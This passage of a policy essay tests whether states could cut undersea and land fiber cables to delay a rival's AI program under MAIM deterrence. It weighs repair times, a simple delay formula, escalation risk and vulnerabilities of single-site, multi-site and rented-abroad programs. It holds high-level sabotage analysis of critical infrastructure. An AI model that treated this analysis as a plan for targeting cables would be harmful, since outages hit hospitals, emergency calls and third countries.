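Cutting more cables also makes the attack harder to deny. One broken cable looks like an anchor accident, but ten breaks on separate routes in one night would look deliberate, and the attacker would lose much of the deniability that made cables an attractive target.

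### Premise 3: the loss lasts long enough

The best evidence for this premise comes from the Red Sea, where repairs off Yemen took about five months after the September 2025 cuts. Scientific American reported that in May 2026, Iranian officials and state-linked media suggested putting Iranian companies in charge of maintaining and repairing the cables in the Strait of Hormuz.

Windward, the maritime data company that said Gulf repairs had paused that month, warned that "any new faults could now become permanent", The National reported. "Permanent" is too strong, since most of the cables that broke off Yemen in 2025 returned to service.

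A state can delay repairs for months only in waters it controls or can threaten. The fiber between a rival's own campuses is usually on land, where repairs take hours or days. To keep a campus offline, an attacker would have to run a sabotage campaign on the rival's soil, which would make premise 4 much harder to defend.

### How the delay compares with destroying chips

A published simulation of strikes on AI computing estimates that destroying a country's AI chips would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years.

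The simulation starts from forecasts of how much computing power the United States and China will have and how fast better software will make each chip more useful. It then removes part of one country's computing power and calculates how much later that country reaches a chosen level of AI. It assumes the country keeps racing and still builds data centers on schedule. In some versions, the attacker also destroys chip factories or keeps destroying 90 percent of new computing power every month.

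Even these attacks cause only limited delays. Destroying up to 90 percent of existing computing power has little effect by itself, because new chips soon replace the old ones. Hitting the most important chip factories instead causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But the government can almost cancel the effect of a combined strike on data centers and factories by giving its leading AI company 90 percent of the surviving computing power. For attacks in the last year before superintelligence, no version produced a delay of more than three years.

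The results depend heavily on forecasts of software progress, which are uncertain. The simulation also leaves out the harm to an AI project if war broke out or investors lost confidence.

Cutting cables would destroy no chips and would not stop factories from making more. A simple estimate of the delay is:

delay = share of the program's work that stops × time until it resumes

The first four rows of the table use this formula. Two days is a fairly slow repair on land, eight weeks is the upper end of an ordinary repair at sea, and most of the 2025 Red Sea repairs took five months.

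| What the attack stops | For how long | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight equal sites | 2 days | 6 hours |
| The whole program | 2 days | 2 days |
| Half the program | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The whole program | 5 months | 5 months |
| Chips destroyed, in the published simulation | Until the country replaces them | About 1 to 5 years |

Only the five-month case comes close to Delaney's six-month threshold. In that case, the attacker would have to stop all the program's work for as long as the cables off Yemen stayed broken, even though rerouting limited the effects of that damage within days. If the links are on land and each repair takes two days, the attacker would have to isolate the whole program about 90 times in a row to cause a six-month delay.

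The formula probably overstates the delay for a prepared program, because an isolated site can keep working. It could understate the delay for an unprepared program, which might need extra time to restart its systems and recover lost work.

A short delay can still matter in a close race. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in AI, so a four-week delay would close less than a sixth of the gap. The delay would be more valuable in the middle of an intelligence recursion, if the weaker state could use those weeks to catch up or negotiate. But the attacker would have to pick the right moment, and Arnold's doubts about observation apply here, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is three weeks or three years from a breakthrough cannot time a four-week delay well.

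### Premise 4: a cut is less likely to start a war

The direct alternative to cutting cables is to strike data centers, as Iran did to Amazon's in the Gulf in March 2026. A missile strike on a data center can kill the people who work there and destroys hardware worth billions of dollars. A severed cable usually injures no one at the scene, and its owner can repair it for a tiny fraction of the cost of a new data center. Delaney notes that states have become used to cyberattacks, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. Cutting a cable at sea is arguably closer to a cyberattack, because states have put up with suspected sabotage of this kind for years without going to war.

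In principle, a reversible attack also leaves room for bargaining, since the attacker can offer to undo the damage if the rival backs down. Cutting cables is poorly suited to this because a cut cable has to be physically repaired, and the attacker can at most offer to let a repair ship through.

Counting deaths at the site also leaves out most of the people affected. Cutting a region's cables could disrupt emergency calls, hospitals and payments for people who have nothing to do with AI, whereas a strike on a remote data center would leave the region's telephones working. *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* lists military logistics, financial markets and disaster response among the uses that even short outages could harm. A death caused by a failed emergency call is harder to trace than one in a bombed building, but the target's government may react just as strongly.

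The target might also believe that a war had begun, since a state preparing an invasion would have good reason to disrupt communications first. If several Pacific cables failed during a crisis over Taiwan, American commanders could not safely assume that China only wanted to slow a training run. China could announce that this was its aim, but it would have good reason to say the same thing if it were about to invade.

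Other kinds of sabotage also risk escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They conclude that fear of retaliation might deter sabotage itself. Cutting one or two cables at sea would very probably fall below any such threshold, but an attack large enough to isolate an AI program might not. The premise is therefore most plausible for the attacks that would do the least to hold back a rival.

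If cable cutting became a recognized step in escalation, accidents would also become more dangerous. With around 200 faults a year, a cable fails somewhere about every two days. If an underwater landslide broke several cables during a tense week, a government that expected sabotage might mistake it for the first move and respond. Arnold fears the same kind of mistake about AI projects. A missile strike carries much less of this risk because few accidents look like one.

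### Premise 5: the attacker suffers less than the target

Some states, such as Iran, have less to lose from broken cables than their rivals do. In MAIM, the attacker is usually the state behind in AI, so it may also have fewer AI exports to protect. *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era* predicts that underwater drones will make sabotage cheaper and reports that Iran already appears to have some designed to attack fixed targets.

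The premise is doubtful for the United States and China. Companies in both countries use the Pacific cables for trade and finance, so China would lose some of its own connections if it cut them. The United States would still have its domestic fiber, which matters far more to its AI companies. A state that can reach its rival's cables should also expect the rival to be able to retaliate in kind.

An attacker could reduce its own losses by moving important traffic to land routes beforehand and choosing the date of the attack, but these preparations might warn its rival.

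Cutting cables would also harm other countries that had no say in the decision, and those with the fewest alternative routes would suffer most. They would probably wait longest for repairs too if an attack kept repair ships busy elsewhere.

Iran has tried to turn harm to third countries into an advantage. The Straits Times reports that one of the security officials who spoke to Reuters said Gulf states should blame Washington for any damage to the cables. If Gulf leaders agreed, they would press the United States to hold back. But they could just as easily conclude that Iran had attacked them and give the United States more help. The attacker cannot control which conclusion they reach, and each additional country it harms may join its opponents.

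### Premise 6: the threat is clear enough to deter

Deterrence requires the rival to know what it should stop doing and what will happen if it doesn't. *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions. The deterring state needs a line that its rival must cross to do the unwanted thing, a way to see whether the rival has crossed it, and a way to tell the rival where the line is. It must be credibly able and credibly willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm has to outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival has to care about what it stands to lose and gain. Cable cutting makes several of these conditions harder to meet.

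The hardest problem is that the more deniable an attack is, the less it deters. Deniability helps an attacker avoid retaliation. In the Baltic, as Opderbeck (2026) observes, those responsible for the ships suspected of damaging cables denied any malice, while many observers suspected that Russia was behind the damage. But if an AI company lost two cables and the foreign government responsible said nothing, the company would sensibly blame an anchor and keep training its model, because only about 1 percent of cable faults are intentional, or roughly two a year, according to industry figures that Steptoe cites.

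Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a project whoever carries it out. This works for what MIRI calls deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, but not for deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the consequences would outweigh the gains even if it succeeded. Anonymous sabotage can deter by denial if it is likely to ruin the project. Losing cables for a few days or weeks would not ruin a large AI project, so the attacker would have to rely on the threat of something worse. For that threat to work, the rival has to know who is making it and what would satisfy them.

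A government could admit the attack to its rival in private and deny it in public. The rival's leaders would understand the warning, and neither side would face public pressure to escalate. This might work between governments that trust their private channels. But the rival could publish the message, and a government could falsely claim credit for an accident. The attacker might have to prove its claim by predicting the next break, which would give the target time to prepare.

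Deterrence does not always require precise threats. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that US generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks. Washington has never said exactly how destructive an attack would have to be, yet no state has brought down the US power grid with one. Delaney makes a similar argument about Russian aircraft near NATO territory. In both examples, though, the other side knows who would respond and that the response could be severe. A state can deter others without saying exactly when it will act, but it does not follow that it can also be vague about whether it acted at all.

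In 2026, Iran combined open threats with deniable activity. In October its officials publicly named cables as possible targets. In November, Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) described at least four vessels, three of them tankers under US sanctions, that had reportedly slowed, circled and switched off their tracking near important cables. The ships' behavior made the threat more believable, and the public statements made clear that it came from Iran. Iran could still deny responsibility if a cable broke.

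Radio Farda's *تهدید کابل‌های اینترنت؛ ایران چگونه هزینهٔ جنگ را بالا می‌برد؟*, a Persian-language report, says that some analysts see the threats as an attempt to strengthen Iran's deterrence but disagree about whether Iran could carry them out. Iran wanted to prevent a military attack rather than stop an AI program. An air campaign is easy to recognize, so Iran's opponents knew what they had to avoid. A threat to cut cables "if your AI becomes too advanced" would be much harder to interpret. Iran also did not rely on cables alone, since a senior security official threatened data centers and AI facilities across the Gulf.

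Tony O'Sullivan, chief executive of the network company RETN, has compared cable cutting with nuclear weapons because the threat matters more than the use. Chik reports in *Deep-sea cable cutting can be a weapon of deterrence like nukes* that O'Sullivan was thinking mainly of public unease. The comparison does not hold for AI. People fear nuclear threats because they know what one bomb can do, but network operators know from long experience that most broken cables do little harm. O'Sullivan accepts that a single cut is far less devastating than a nuclear weapon, and he considers naive network design the greater danger to the internet.

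The rival also has to expect to lose less by stopping its AI program than by having it sabotaged. Critics at the research organization RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much either way, so it may as well continue. Their objection is stronger for cable cuts, because a state that ignores the threat might lose four weeks, while one that gives up superintelligence loses whatever it hoped to gain from it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that early sabotage is still useful because it signals that harsher measures will follow. On that view, cutting a cable serves as a warning of missile strikes, and its effect depends on whether the rival believes the missiles would follow.

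Cutting cables could also make the attacker's other tools less useful. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a stable system of mutual threats requires that each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Much of that spying happens over networks. If a campus loses its outside links, foreign hackers lose their access too, and the attacker may no longer know whether the project it wanted to slow down is still running. Operators who prepare for isolation will also make their campuses harder to hack, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that such hardening would leave attackers with only missiles.

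### Three targets

The premises are stronger for some AI programs than for others. The table compares programs that do all their training at one domestic site, split a training run across several domestic sites, or rent their computing abroad.

| | Single domestic campus | Run across several domestic sites | Country that rents computing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links that matter most | Land fiber to staff and users | Land fiber between the sites | Submarine cables and fiber across borders |
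| What isolation stops | Outside access, and training if the site is unprepared | Joint training, until engineers regroup the sites | Almost all control and use of the rented machines |
| Usual repair time | Hours or days | Hours or days | Weeks at sea, months in hostile waters |
| Likely delay to the program | None to a few days | Hours to a few days per attack | Up to the full length of the isolation |
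| Who else suffers | Nearby towns and businesses | Users along several routes | Much of the country, and often its neighbors |

The argument fails at premise 1 for a single domestic campus if the operator has prepared, and usually at premise 3 if it has not. The attacker would have to damage fiber inside the rival's borders, which is more provocative than cutting a cable in international waters, and would gain a few days at most. A state that considered the project an immediate threat to its survival would have little reason to choose such a weak measure.

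A training run that spans several sites is more exposed because it depends on links hundreds of kilometers long, which can't be fenced off. An attack could stop a synchronous run for hours or days, and a series of attacks might persuade the company to stop combining its sites. That would set the company back if no single site were large enough for the planned model, but the company could continue with a smaller group of sites or use a method that needs less bandwidth. Wildeford and Delaney list distributed training among the developments that would make AI harder to sabotage, but they have attacks on buildings in mind. Spreading out protects a program against missiles but makes it more dependent on fiber, so a company worried about both missiles and cable cuts needs spare routes as well as spare sites.

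The country that rents chips abroad comes closest to satisfying the first three premises. If it loses its last international link, its engineers can no longer control the machines or use the models that run on them. A job already running may continue, since the chips are in another country and still have power. Someone there could copy the finished model onto a drive and fly it home. But the engineers could not fix a serious fault in the meantime, and any service that relied on the rented machines would stop.

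But such a country is rarely the kind of rival MAIM is about, because a state that has to rent its chips is unlikely to be first to superintelligence. The main exception would be a large power that rented abroad because export controls kept it from buying enough chips, but a large power usually has many international links. Its opponents could also simply persuade or order the foreign data centers to cancel the contract, which would stop the work completely without breaking a cable or disrupting anyone else's connection.

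### How a target can adapt

States have protected their communication links against rivals before. In 1902, Britain completed the "All Red Line", a telegraph network whose land connections stayed on British-held territory. In a Hoover Institution paper on undersea cables, Arquilla places the network in an earlier era of great-power competition. An AI program could similarly keep its training sites and the fiber between them in one country. Many American companies already do this for commercial reasons.

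Two RAND proposals would make this kind of resilience part of AI strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry better able to withstand disruption. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

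Supporters of MAIM are warier of such measures, because nobody could stop a project that was immune to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. An underground data center might alarm a rival for that reason, but a second fiber route or another repair ship probably would not, since hospitals, banks and internet users need them too.
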